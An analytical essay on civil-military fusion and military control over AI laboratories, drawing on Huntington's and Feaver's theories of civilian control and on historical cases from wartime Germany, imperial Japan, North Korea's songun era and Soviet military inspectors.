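# Civil-military fusion and military control over AI research organisations

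## What civil-military fusion means and who controls whom

Civil-military fusion is any arrangement that merges civilian research and industry with military development. For example, a defence ministry may buy software from a company, pay for a university laboratory, station officers in a factory, or put a research programme under a general. The similar term "military-civil fusion" refers specifically to China's state policy, which has been a national strategy under Xi Jinping since the mid-2010s.

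Governments pursue fusion because much technology is dual-use, which means it has both civilian and military uses. Software that finds diseased crops in satellite photographs can, with some retraining, find tanks, and the same engineers can write both versions. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems, train general-purpose models. These models are almost inevitably dual-use, since one that can draft reports for an insurer can also draft them for an army staff.

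The usual worry about fusion is capture, in which an organisation serves an outside body's aims instead of its founding ones. A laboratory can cooperate with the military and take its money for years without being captured, as long as it keeps doing what its founders intended. Capture can also happen without military money, when a laboratory chooses its projects to please a ministry that might fund it later.

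### Four controllers and five degrees of control

"Military control" of a laboratory may mean control by any of four bodies. The first is the uniformed officers, who are bound by orders passed down a chain of command. The second, above them in most countries, is a defence ministry led by a civilian. Even the most senior commanders must be subordinate to civilian leaders, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University. To protect this separation, the US Congress barred recently retired generals from serving as Secretary of Defense, although it made an exception for James Mattis, whose nomination prompted The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* The third is the wider state, including legislatures, courts and other ministries, which have their own powers over a laboratory and often disagree with the defence ministry about how to use them. The fourth,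 in one-party states, is the ruling party, which may command the army itself, as the Communist Party does in China.

These bodies need to be considered separately because of how civilian control of the military is defined. In *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, the historian Richard Kohn (1997) defines it as a condition in which officials outside the professional armed forces make or approve every government decision about security. He adds that in practice it is a process and a matter of degree, measured by weighing the relative influence of officers and civilians. A country can have civilian control without being a democracy, though in his view no democracy can do without it. It follows that a party dictatorship may control its generals very tightly, and that a laboratory taken over by a civilian minister is under state control but not under the control of officers.

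The term "civilian control" is also used more loosely. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* uses it to describe the case made by the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) in its 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The argument is that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, so an AI supplier should not hold a veto over how the forces use its model. Kohn's definition supports part of this, because a supplier whose terms settle how an army may fight has taken a decision that he reserves for public officials. But a company is outside the chain of command, so it is not disobeying anyone when it declines to sell on certain terms.

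Whoever the controller is, the control itself comes in degrees. Five are worth separating, each with an example:

1. The military is a customer and buys what the organisation offers: Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence ministry, as Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports.
2. The military sets conditions: the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "all lawful purposes", in the words that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes from its spokesman.
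3. The military holds first claim on output: under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the US government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers.
4. The military supervises from inside: Soviet arms factories had resident military inspectors who could reject what the factory made.
5. The military commands: during the Second World War the US Army ran the atomic bomb project, and its scientific laboratory answered to a general.

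A company can refuse a customer or the customer's conditions if it is willing to lose the sale. From the third degree of control upward, the law or the chain of command removes that choice. The amount of money involved is a poor guide to the degree of control. A very large customer may have no say in how a laboratory runs, while an inspector on a modest salary can stop a production line.

### Huntington's two kinds of civilian control

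Once a laboratory is under military command, the public's control over it can be no stronger than civilian control over the officers. The political scientist Peter Feaver described why civilian control is difficult in a 1996 article, whose abstract Contemporary Thinkers reprints. A state needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. The answer to this problem that most American officers learn comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957).

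Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control. Civilians decide when and for what ends to use force, and officers plan and run the operations without civilian interference. In return, officers stay out of politics and serve whichever group holds legitimate authority. He expected this to produce an army that was politically weak but militarily strong. Under the alternative, subjective control, civilians remake the military to resemble the society around it and intervene in professional matters as they please. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) describes this as Huntington's worst case, because he thought officers who had to defer to civilians on military questions would lose wars.

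Kohn points out that the more autonomy the bargain gives officers, the less civilians actually control. Huntington's account may also be circular. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of rival theories for African democracies, observes that he defines objective control by the professionalism of officers, and professionalism by their willingness to obey civilians. It suggests avoiding this problem by treating obedience as something officers trade for autonomy, so that obedience has a cause and is not merely part of a definition.

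The historical evidence mostly goes against the prediction. Owens, drawing on Eliot Cohen and Feaver, notes that Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt constantly interfered with their generals and won their wars, and that American practice in the Cold War was closer to subjective control. *Huntington in Canada: The Triumph of Subjective Control* (Kasurak, 2020) reports that the Canadian armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963, while politicians have largely ignored them.

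Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, challenges the assumption that political and military matters can be cleanly separated. She opens with the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, during which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. He later explained that as a "technician" he needed them for his operational objectives, while the war itself was the civilians' responsibility. Brooks takes this as a sign of how narrowly he understood his job.

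Her objection applies more strongly to research than to troop numbers. Which capability to build next, what test a system must pass and who may see the results are technical questions, so an officer in charge of a laboratory could claim all of them under Huntington's bargain. But they are also policy questions, and a minister who kept to the civilian side of the line would leave most of the important decisions about the laboratory to its commander.

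### Feaver's model: obedience as a calculation

Feaver's own theory, set out in *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003), drops the assumption that officers obey because they are professionals. It treats civilians as principals and officers as their agents, like employers and employees, and says that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking". "Shirking" is a slightly misleading word, because it includes labouring hard for goals that the principal does not share. It also includes leaking to the press, delaying, and inflating the cost of a mission the officer dislikes. *Agency Theory* compares the last case to taking a car to a mechanic, where the owner depends for advice on the person who gains from the expensive repair.

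Principals can respond by monitoring their agents. Feaver's methods range from light ones, such as selecting senior officers carefully and relying on journalists and think tanks to raise the alarm, to audits and, most intrusive of all, taking back the delegated authority. Owens notes that principals monitor less closely as monitoring becomes more burdensome. They can also punish, through budget cuts, forced retirement, military courts or a public rebuke. Most economic versions of the model assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal detects the offence. Feaver's main addition is to drop that assumption. President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951, and in Owens's summary of Feaver, the dismissal shaped how much punishment officers expected for the rest of the Cold War. Under President Clinton they expected much less, and shirked more. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military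 Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) uses MacArthur and Colin Powell as two cases where insubordination is hardly in doubt. Powell scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but kept his post.

Reduced to a line, the agent obeys when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* the chance that the principal punishes what it detects, *L* the loss that the punishment inflicts and *g* the gain from disobeying. If punishment is certain, *q* is 1 and drops out.

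The same arithmetic works with a laboratory as the agent and a ministry as the principal. Suppose a ministry pays a laboratory to keep twenty researchers on a military project for a year. The managers would rather move ten of them to a commercial product, which would bring in an extra $6 million. If the ministry finds out, it will cancel future work worth $40 million. If an audit catches the move one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = $4 million, which is less than the $6 million gain, so the managers move the researchers. A better audit that catches it one time in four raises the expected loss to $10 million, so they comply. Now suppose the managers suspect that the ministry has nobody else to turn to and would cancel only half the time. With the same audit and contract, the expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.5 × 40 = $5 million, and the managers move the researchers again.

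A military contract can be a small share of an AI company's revenue. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* noted that Anthropic's $200 million contract was about one per cent of the $18 billion in revenue then projected for 2026. It concluded that the Pentagon's leverage came instead from a supply-chain risk designation, which might force other companies to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

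A laboratory usually has a second principal, its board. With the better audit and certain punishment described earlier, defying the ministry carries an expected loss of $10 million. If the board orders the managers to move the ten researchers, they cannot obey both principals. If the board would notice disobedience nine times in ten and its punishment is equivalent to an $8 million loss for the managers, obeying the ministry has an expected cost of $7.2 million. Obeying the board has an expected cost of $4 million, which is the $10 million loss minus the $6 million they gain from the move, so they obey the board. The audit that was enough when the ministry was the only principal no longer deters them. To prevail, the ministry would need an expected penalty above $13.2 million (6 + 7.2), which means catching the move about one time in three.

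Suppose next that the project becomes secret and the directors lack permission to see it. Their chance of noticing drops from nine in ten to one in ten, which reduces the expected penalty from the board to $0.8 million. Obeying the ministry is now the cheaper option, because the board no longer has the information it needs to use its legal powers, even though those powers haven't changed.

Two principals who want the same thing are stronger than either alone, since their penalties add up to an expected $17.2 million, but only as long as they talk to each other. If the managers use the ten researchers for a scheme of their own, also worth $6 million to them, and let each principal think that the other asked for it, each may hesitate to punish. If both punish only one time in four, the expected loss falls to $4.3 million, which is less than the scheme is worth to the managers. Kohn warns of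 the same problem in government, where an army under several civilian authorities can play them off against each other. Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) likewise treats divided civilian leadership as a source of weak control. Simply adding overseers may therefore not make a laboratory safer.

Feaver restricts the model to countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. *Agency Theory* argues that this is too cautious, because regional bodies can punish a coup from outside, as southern African states did in Lesotho in 1998. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds to the model the culture of each armed service, which shapes how its officers behave as agents. Laboratories presumably have cultures too, and a researcher who objects to weapons work may not be weighing penalties at all. Unlike punishing an army, punishing a laboratory carries no risk of a coup. Laboratory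 staff can also resign, or the company can turn down the next contract, and Feaver would not count either as shirking in the sense he applies to soldiers. He holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", and that officers must carry out even a foolish order, but a private company that has signed no agreement with a ministry has no such duty to obey it.

### Two classic warnings

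Huntington and Feaver both ask how civilians keep control of the military. The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, considered what a modern society would look like if they lost it. He thought that power was passing from the businessman, a specialist in bargaining, to the soldier, a specialist in violence, mainly because of air war. Once bombs fall on everyone, he argued, the whole nation becomes a single technical enterprise, and its leaders judge every social change by what it adds to fighting strength. In the state he sketched, plebiscites replace elections, rival parties and legislatures disappear, and independent associations survive only in secret. The rulers hold down civilian consumption and use war scares to keep people willing to accept it.

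In Lasswell's garrison state, soldiers acquire the skills of civilian managers, so officers and executives become hard to tell apart. He expected scientists and engineers to keep some standing because they can show by impersonal tests that their proposals work. This would make the garrison state less rigid than the military states of antiquity, and research would continue under military rule.

Lasswell offered this as a picture of the probable and said that it was "not inevitable". It has held up poorly for the United States. Feaver argues, in a passage that *Agency Theory* quotes, that American society grew more individualistic during the Cold War and that the courts expanded individual rights. He was answering Huntington, who had wanted the country to move toward the conservative values of its officers, but the evidence also counts against Lasswell. Desch's main thesis conflicts with Lasswell's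 too, since Desch finds civilian control weakest when the external threat is lowest. The mechanism Lasswell described, the habit of valuing all technical work by its use in war, has held up better.

Dwight Eisenhower, a general before he was president, gave the other warning in his televised farewell of 17 January 1961. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had no armaments industry before the Second World War and now had a permanent one. He called the industry necessary but feared "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". He predicted only that the potential for misplaced power "exists and will persist". According to the editorial introduction to a teaching edition of Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)*, he can fairly be faulted for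 overlooking how his own administration's nuclear policy had helped the complex grow.

In a less famous passage, Eisenhower went on to say that a growing share of research was conducted "for, by, or at the direction of" the federal government, and that a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". Lasswell imagined soldiers in command, but Eisenhower was describing the first and second degrees of control. In his account, nobody gives scientists orders, but the government is such a large customer that they arrange their work around it. He also named an "equal and opposite danger", that public policy might become the captive of a scientific and technological elite.

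## How armed forces gained priority over other state bodies: Germany, Japan and North Korea

Lasswell's garrison state was a forecast, but three states have placed their armed forces, or a body set up to run them, above the rest of the government. Germany did so in the last two years of the First World War, Japan in the years before 1945, and North Korea between 1998 and 2016. In each case a legal rule let the military bypass the ministers who would normally have overruled it, and none of the three militaries gained this position through a successful coup.

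### Germany, 1916–1918

Germany's 1871 constitution gave the emperor command of the army in peace and war. 1914-1918-Online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020) explains that neither the chancellor nor the Reichstag, the elected parliament, could interfere with that command. The chancellor ran the civilian government, and in wartime the chief of the Prussian General Staff ran operations and issued orders in the emperor's name. No committee stood above them, so only the emperor could settle their disputes. Once the First World War began, Wilhelm II mostly avoided doing so.

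A second rule, the Prussian Law of Siege of 1851, extended military power to the home front. It took effect when the emperor declared a state of war on 31 July 1914. Executive power in each district passed to the local army commander, and civil officials had to obey him. The Reichstag still controlled the budget and could have stopped the war by refusing to fund it, but it approved the first war loans unanimously. It also gave some of its lawmaking power to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represented the German states.

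For two years this fell well short of military rule. Erich von Falkenhayn, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1914, kept the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, out of operations but largely left politics to him. In April 1916 the emperor backed Bethmann Hollweg against commanders who wanted submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. On 29 August 1916 the emperor replaced Falkenhayn with Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, the popular victors of the Eastern Front. Historians call their headquarters the Third Supreme Command because it was the army's third leadership of the war. The constitution had not changed, but the new commanders used its gaps as Falkenhayn had not.

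#### The Hindenburg Programme

Until then the Prussian War Ministry had let the output of weapons and shells rise only as fast as the output of the explosives needed to fill the shells. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Organization of War Economies (Germany)* (2014), arms manufacturers protested that the ministry cared too much about quality and was cutting into their profits. The new command sided with the manufacturers. Its Hindenburg Programme of autumn 1916 aimed to double the output of ammunition and trench mortars and to treble that of artillery and machine guns, regardless of cost. Yet it raised the monthly target for propellant only from about 10,000 tonnes to 12,000, which was too little to fire twice as many shells.

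To carry out the programme, the army created a War Office on 1 November 1916 under General Wilhelm Groener, a railway expert. Pöhlmann (2016) notes in *Prussian War Ministry* that the office belonged to the War Ministry on paper but in practice followed directives from Hindenburg and Ludendorff. The office took over the ministry's weapons purchasing and its raw materials section. The war minister, Adolf Wild von Hohenborn, had criticised Hindenburg's plans for compulsory labour, and he lost his post a few days before the War Office opened.

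The War Office could requisition raw materials, subsidise new factories, control investment and close small firms. Of some 1,700 cotton mills operating before the war, only 70 were running in 1918. Factories stayed in private hands, but public spending grew from just under 17 per cent of the national product in 1914 to over 70 per cent in 1917. About 200 "war corporations", privately owned companies under state supervision, organised the users of raw materials. 1914-1918-Online describes them as fairly efficient, but also as favouring large firms and easily evading state control.

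Scientists were also involved in the programme. Fritz Haber, the chemist who introduced poison gas to the battlefield, brought one of the government's industrial planners together with Colonel Max Bauer, the staff officer who probably drafted the programme. Haber's institute in Berlin, a civilian foundation opened in 1912, spent much of the war developing gas weapons for the army. The Supreme Command also wanted to close universities to free up manpower, but never managed to. Pöhlmann thinks the War Ministry's officers understood that technology mattered but lacked any skill in managing research and development, and that this is partly why they lost responsibility to the General Staff.

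#### The Auxiliary Service Law

The new factories needed workers whom the army had already conscripted. By 1916 the army had exempted 1.2 million men to work, including 740,000 who were fit for military service. Hindenburg and Ludendorff wanted compulsory labour for everyone else. The *Gesetz über den vaterländischen Hilfsdienst* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1916) required every man from 17 to 60 who was not in the armed forces to do war work.

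Under the *Auxiliary Service Law (December 1916)* (1916), translated in German History in Documents and Images, a man who received a written summons had two weeks to find a job in the war economy. If he failed, a committee chaired by an officer assigned him one, and he could be imprisoned for a year if he refused it. A man already in war work could not move to a better job without a certificate that his employer had agreed to let him go.

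The Reichstag insisted on concessions before it would pass the bill. A worker whose employer withheld the certificate he needed to leave could appeal to a committee of three employers' representatives and three workers' representatives, chaired by a War Office official. The law listed better working conditions elsewhere as a good reason to leave, so a lathe operator with a higher offer from another arms factory could ask the committee for his certificate. Firms with at least fifty workers had to let them elect a standing committee. If an employer rejected an arbitrator's ruling on wages, his workers could get their certificates and leave. A committee of fifteen deputies also had to approve general regulations under the law.

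The bill passed with 235 votes in favour, according to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's official record. It was intended to tie workers to their factories but gave them a legal way to leave, and Hindenburg later denounced the concessions as harmful. The generals could override a minister in private, but they still needed parliament to pass a law before they could conscript labour.

#### Coal, trains and the results

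The Hindenburg Programme ran into trouble in its first winter. New factories used up steel, coal and space on trains before they had produced any shells. EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* describes a wave of high-priced contracts, followed by transport bottlenecks and a growing gap between industry's demand for coal and the mines' output.

A severe frost at the end of January 1917 made matters worse. A War Ministry memorandum in German History in Documents and Images' *The Impact on Popular Morale (March 1917)* (1917) quotes the army command for the industrial region of Rhineland-Westphalia as reporting that the coal shortage had forced a number of larger firms to shut. The longer German extract, *Die Auswirkung auf die öffentliche Moral (März 1917)* (1917), adds that almost no coal was delivered even after the weather turned milder, so the frost cannot have been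 the only cause of the shortage. Steel output in February was about 250,000 tonnes below plan, and explosives output also missed its target.

Between the start of the programme and the summer of 1917, the German army's field guns on the Western Front rose from 5,300 to 6,700 and its heavy guns from 3,700 to 4,300. But Germany's enemies were increasing their output faster. In 1917 a German division had 108 light machine guns, compared with 192 in a British division and 432 in a French one. Civilian industry shrank as a result of the effort, and by 1918 it was producing 57 per cent of what it had in 1913.

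The generals were not to blame for all of this, because the Allied blockade had cut Germany off from imports. In *The pity of peace*, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl argues that Germany's resource base was too small and that misallocation probably contributed to the outcome. A well-run War Ministry might also have lost the industrial contest, but it would presumably have wasted less coal on unfinished factories.

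#### Did the army use industry, or industry the army?

In *Army, Industry, and Labor in Germany, 1914-1918*, the historian Gerald Feldman (1966) complicates the standard account of these years as a "silent dictatorship" of the generals, which makes industry look like their instrument. He accepts that the army planned and directed the mobilisation, but treats this as a responsibility it had largely not expected. The book's contents list shows that his chapter on the programme and the War Office is subtitled "The Triumph of Heavy Industry", and the next, on the labour law, "The Triumph of Labor".

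The evidence for his view is good. Steel producers had joined the campaign to remove Falkenhayn, and the programme gave the arms firms the policy they had been demanding, maximum output with little attention to price. Groener's case is even stronger evidence. As head of the War Office, General Groener ran the economy and supervised these firms. He worked with the trade unions and moved against war profiteering, which antagonised the leaders of heavy industry, and he was out of office by 15 August 1917. If capture means serving an outside body's aims, the War Office was at least as much at risk of capture by its suppliers as they were by the army.

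Feldman's reading is less convincing outside economic policy. The decisions that mattered most for the war, on submarines and on who should be chancellor, came from the Supreme Command. In January 1917 Hindenburg and Ludendorff got Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg to consent to unrestricted submarine warfare, which he had resisted because he expected it to bring in the United States, as it soon did. On 12 July they threatened to resign unless the emperor dismissed Bethmann Hollweg, who offered his own resignation the same day. In terms of Feaver's model, the two generals were too popular for the emperor to punish, so they could block his decisions by threatening to resign.

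This kind of veto lasts only while those who use it remain popular. The Supreme Command's influence began to slip in the autumn of 1917, when the submarines were failing to win the war and the Reichstag forced out the next chancellor, Georg Michaelis, without the generals' help. A year later, with defeat certain, Ludendorff himself agreed to parliamentary reforms, hoping for milder armistice terms. The new chancellor, Max von Baden, then used the generals' own method and threatened to resign unless Ludendorff went. The emperor let Ludendorff go on 26 October 1918, and the government placed the armed forces under civilian authority the same day. Revolution ended the empire two weeks later. Pöhlmann (2014), in *Oberste Heeresleitung (OHL)*, concludes that the high command had neither the constitutional authority nor the means to direct the politics and economy of a large industrial state, and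 that its attempt to do so was "fatal".

### Japan: a seat that only the army could fill

Japanese officers had studied the Prussian system, and Japan's constitution of 1889 contained a similar gap. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. In practice, the chiefs of the two general staffs advised him on operations without going through the prime minister. This arrangement was known as the independence of the supreme command. The army staff had reported to the throne separately from the army ministry since 1878.

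The arrangement left unclear how much counted as "command". Article 12 dealt separately with the size and organisation of the forces, which cabinets argued were ordinary government business. In 1930 the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted limits on the fleet under the London Naval Treaty against the advice of the naval staff. His opponents accused him of violating the independence of the supreme command. He got the treaty ratified, but a nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the following year.

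Independent command kept civilians out of military affairs, but a separate rule allowed the military into civilian ones. In 1900 the government of Yamagata Aritomo, himself a field marshal, decreed that the ministers of the army and navy must be senior officers on active service. An officer on active service depends on his service for his next posting, and by custom the army's own leaders chose the candidate for the army ministry. The veto then worked as follows:

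1. The army minister disagrees with the cabinet and resigns.
2. The army's leaders decline to name a successor.
3. The prime minister cannot appoint a civilian or a retired general in his place, so the cabinet is incomplete and has to resign.
4. Whoever tries to form the next cabinet has to come to terms with the army first.

In December 1912 Japan's army minister, Uehara Yūsaku, resigned because the cabinet of Saionji Kinmochi, which was trying to cut spending, had refused his request for two new divisions for Korea. The army offered no replacement, and the cabinet fell within days. The public reaction was so hostile that the next government also collapsed, after about two months. In 1913 its successor opened the army and navy ministries to officers who had left active service. The army still got its two divisions in 1915.

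No cabinet appointed a retired officer under the relaxed rule. In 1936, after young officers murdered several senior statesmen in a failed coup, Hirota Kōki's government restored the active-service requirement. The official reason was to ensure that generals whom the army had just purged for sympathising with the rebels could not return as ministers. The army had already used its control of the war minister's post to oppose several of Hirota's cabinet candidates, including Yoshida Shigeru for foreign minister.

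The army used its veto again in January 1937, when the emperor asked Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general, to form a government. Many officers resented Ugaki for abolishing four divisions when he was army minister in the 1920s. The army's leaders refused to supply a minister, and he gave up within a week. In July 1940 the army brought down the government of Prime Minister Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral who opposed the alliance it wanted with Germany. The army minister, Hata Shunroku, resigned, and the army named no replacement. The next government signed the pact with Germany and Italy that September.

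The rule's importance can be overstated. The army made its largest gain in power in 1931, when its forces in Manchuria started a war without the cabinet's permission, and the relaxed version of the rule was then in force. Assassination and fear of further mutinies probably intimidated politicians as much as any ordinance did. The rule also only let the army block governments. The army could not appoint a prime minister, and it had to accept several whom it disliked. But when an organisation can use a veto repeatedly, others tend to adjust their proposals in advance, so the three famous cases understate the rule's effect.

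Japan gave the military priority in the economy by statute. The National General Mobilisation Law of 1938 let the government control labour, materials, wages and prices by decree. It also let the government order companies and research institutes to carry out experiments. When members of parliament interrupted an army officer explaining the bill, he told them to shut up. Officers also worked in the Cabinet Planning Board, which planned how materials were allocated.

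Japan still had no single set of military priorities, because the army and the navy each had their own staff, minister and access to the emperor. The two services sometimes duplicated scientific research. During the war the army sponsored research on an atomic bomb at Riken, a leading civilian institute in Tokyo, while the navy paid for a separate project at Kyoto Imperial University. Neither project came close to producing a weapon. In November 1943 the government created a Ministry of Munitions, largely to stop the services competing for aircraft and materials, but they continued to compete.

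In Japan, leading the government did not give even a general command of the army and navy staffs. Tōjō Hideki was both prime minister and army minister from 1941, but neither post gave him authority over the army's chief of staff. In February 1944 he made himself chief of staff as well, which gave him control of the army's operations but not the navy's.

The system ended with Japan's defeat, and the veto almost prevented the surrender. In August 1945 the six most senior leaders split three against three over the Allied terms, and the emperor broke the tie by accepting them. The army minister, Anami Korechika, opposed the decision. Some officers urged him to resign, which would probably have brought down the cabinet before it could surrender. He stayed in office, signed the surrender document with the other ministers and killed himself the next morning. The occupation authorities then had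 the army and navy ministries dissolved, and Article 66 of the 1947 constitution requires every minister to be a civilian.

### North Korea: songun and the National Defence Commission

After his father, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, Kim Jong Il called his way of governing songun, or "military first". North Korea was entering a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the civilian system for distributing food and goods was breaking down. Songun put the army first in both resource allocation and doctrine. Orthodox communism treats the working class as the leading force of the revolution, but songun gave that role to soldiers.

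North Korea's armed forces gained priority through the National Defence Commission, which had existed since 1972 as a subordinate body. Kim Jong Il became its chairman in 1993. The constitution of September 1998 abolished the presidency as a working office and declared his dead father, Kim Il Sung, president for eternity. It also made the commission the state's highest military organ and gave its chairman command of all the armed forces. A civilian cabinet ran the ordinary economy, but the ministry for the armed forces was outside the cabinet and reported to the commission. The head of parliament's standing committee received foreign ambassadors as the formal head of state, but he described the commission's chairmanship as the highest post in the country.

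The revision of April 2009 turned this practice into law. It named the chairman the "supreme leader" and put him in charge of all state affairs, not only defence. It added songun to the constitution beside *juche*, the older doctrine of self-reliance. The commission also gained the power to cancel any decision by another state body that conflicted with its own decisions or the chairman's orders. It could therefore overrule a cabinet minister's plan for the electricity supply, for example, on any point it considered its business. On paper, this was the widest power that any of the three countries gave to a military body.

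In industry, songun built on an existing division. Since the 1970s North Korea had kept its arms factories in a "second economy" with its own committee, separate supplies and priority access to scarce materials. The head of that committee later sat on the National Defence Commission. From the early 2000s the official economic policy put the defence industry first, with farming and consumer goods developing alongside it. Soldiers built power stations and worked on farms, and army units ran trading companies to earn foreign currency. Research had the same priorities, and a separate academy for defence science developed missiles while civilian institutes lacked resources. The army's priority as an institution did not always benefit its members, and many ordinary conscripts went hungry.

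Whether this amounted to military rule is disputed. The argument that it did rests on the decay of the ruling Workers' Party's top bodies. No party congress met between 1980 and 2016, and the Central Committee apparently held no full meeting between 1993 and 2010. Kim Jong Il governed largely through personal aides and a commission that included many generals, and he appeared in public with officers far more often than with economic officials. An outside observer could reasonably have concluded that the army had replaced the party.

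The opposing view is that the party never lost control. Kim Jong Il was its general secretary from 1997 and decided which officers rose. Political officers throughout the army reported through a separate party channel, and commanders needed their agreement for important orders. A party department oversaw the arms industry, so even the second economy was under party supervision. Several members of the National Defence Commission were party or security officials who held military ranks but had no career as commanders. There is no known case of the generals removing a premier or forcing a policy on Kim, whereas Ludendorff and the Japanese army both did this to their civilian leaders.

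The evidence favours the second view if "the party" means the network of personnel files, political officers and appointments that Kim inherited from his father. The view seems to me too strong only if the term means the party's congresses and committees, which were dormant. Later events also support it. In July 2012 a meeting of the party's Politburo stripped the chief of the general staff, Ri Yong Ho, of all his posts, and no resistance from the army became public. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in December 2011, held a party congress in May 2016. The following month parliament replaced the National Defence Commission with a State Affairs Commission, which included the premier and senior party officials and had a remit covering the state in general. References to songun disappeared from the constitution in 2019. The military government probably never controlled Kim Jong Un, since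 he could abolish it at a single sitting of parliament.

### What the three had in common

In all three countries the military's leaders had direct access to the head of state, and nobody below him could overrule them. Wilhelm II and the Japanese emperor had the authority to settle disputes between soldiers and ministers but seldom did so, and the side that could cause more trouble tended to win. Kim Jong Il used his authority constantly, and the arrangement strengthened him and weakened his generals.

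Each system also included a veto over the government, though its holder differed. Hindenburg and Ludendorff had no legal right to choose a chancellor, so their veto depended on their reputation and ended when they lost it. The Japanese army's veto came from the rules for appointing ministers, so it did not depend on winning battles or on public favour, and it lasted for decades. In North Korea, a commission chaired by the ruler could cancel other bodies' decisions, which gave him another way to control them.

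The third shared condition, first claim on labour and materials, affected factories and laboratories most directly. This priority doesn't produce military rule by itself. The US Army had it for the atomic bomb project while an elected president remained in charge, and Soviet arms factories had it under a party that kept its marshals subordinate. It became dangerous in Germany and Japan because no civilian body could compare the military's demands with what the economy could supply. In Germany, the War Ministry had made that comparison for explosives until the Supreme Command took over the job.

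Legislatures made a difference. The Reichstag used its control of money and statutes to win workers their committees even when the generals were most powerful. The Japanese parliament had less control, because under Article 71 of the constitution the previous year's budget continued if it refused to pass a new one. North Korea's parliament approved whatever the leadership put before it.

Civilian leaders also let the military make decisions when no rule required them to. 1914-1918-Online recounts that when Hindenburg and Ludendorff first raised unrestricted submarine warfare in 1916, Bethmann Hollweg replied that the Supreme Command's view of the military situation had to be the essential factor. His real objection was that the United States would enter the war, a political judgement well within his authority as chancellor. By treating the question as a military one, he left the decision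 to the generals, who made it a little over four months later.

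## Military inspectors and secret institutes in the Soviet Union

The Soviet army had first claim on the economy for about sixty years but never ran it. In 1927 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the chief of the general staff, and another senior commander asked for power over the arms industry's appointments, plans and investment. Joseph Stalin's government refused, and Tukhachevsky later resigned, probably for that reason. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) suggests that Stalin preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists at odds. Arms factories therefore stayed under civilian ministries, and the army dealt with them as a customer, though it could station its own officers in the factories with the power to refuse goods.

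### One order, from the commission to the plant

From December 1957 the link between the army and its suppliers was the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK. A deputy premier headed it, according to *Military-Industrial Commission of the Soviet Union*. Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, describes it as a body that carried out policy and seldom originated it. The defence ministry, the state planners and nine arms-producing ministries all had seats. An order for a new missile went roughly as follows:

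1. The armed service that wanted the missile wrote the requirement, with help from its own research institutes.
2. The lead design organisation drafted a decree that named every participant, task, budget and deadline.
3. The VPK checked that the design was feasible and that the factories could make it. Its approval turned the draft into a "VPK decision", which bound everyone named in it by law.
4. The ministries passed the work to their institutes, design bureaus and factories. The aviation ministry might build the missile and the radio ministry its guidance system. If one held up the other, the VPK intervened.
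5. At the factory, the resident military representative, or *voenpred*, inspected and tested the finished missiles and accepted or rejected them.

Designers who had signed up to a binding decree avoided risks. They reused parts they knew they could get, since a new component meant relying on an untried supplier. American engineers who took apart the Soviet SA-6 anti-aircraft missile found components identical to those in several other Soviet missiles fielded over more than ten years. The SA-6's engine had no fuel control system, which made it simple but less efficient away from the speed and altitude it was designed for.

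Military priority also covered supplies. *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990) describes how planners set aside the army's share first and left the remainder for the rest of the economy. Factories had to finish military orders before civilian ones. If an arms plant ran short of metal, the local party secretary could take some from a nearby civilian plant. The system had limits, because officials resisted sudden demands that would wreck existing plans and because too many orders had priority. Priority could come from the Council of Ministers, the defence ministry, the VPK or an industrial ministry, and an overbooked factory completed the easiest orders.

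### The inspectors at work

The archives that Markevich and Harrison used cover the late 1920s to the late 1940s, before the VPK existed, when military representatives were already in the factories. The army needed them because each factory's own quality department answered to the director, whose bonus depended on output. When one quality chief refused to pass defective goods without a written order, the director gave him one and sacked him two months later.

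A 1930 reform gave the military representatives a separate line of authority. They could enter any part of the plant at any hour, read its technical documents, and stop acceptance or even production if the goods were substandard. Only the defence ministry could pay them. By 1938 there were two to three thousand representatives and support staff, and by 1940 there were 20,281. At one factory in 1947, the quality department's staff averaged 400 roubles a month, while the military officers earned up to 2,000. A quality worker at another factory complained that the military team needed only 40 minutes a day to take its decisions and could spend the rest of the day idle.

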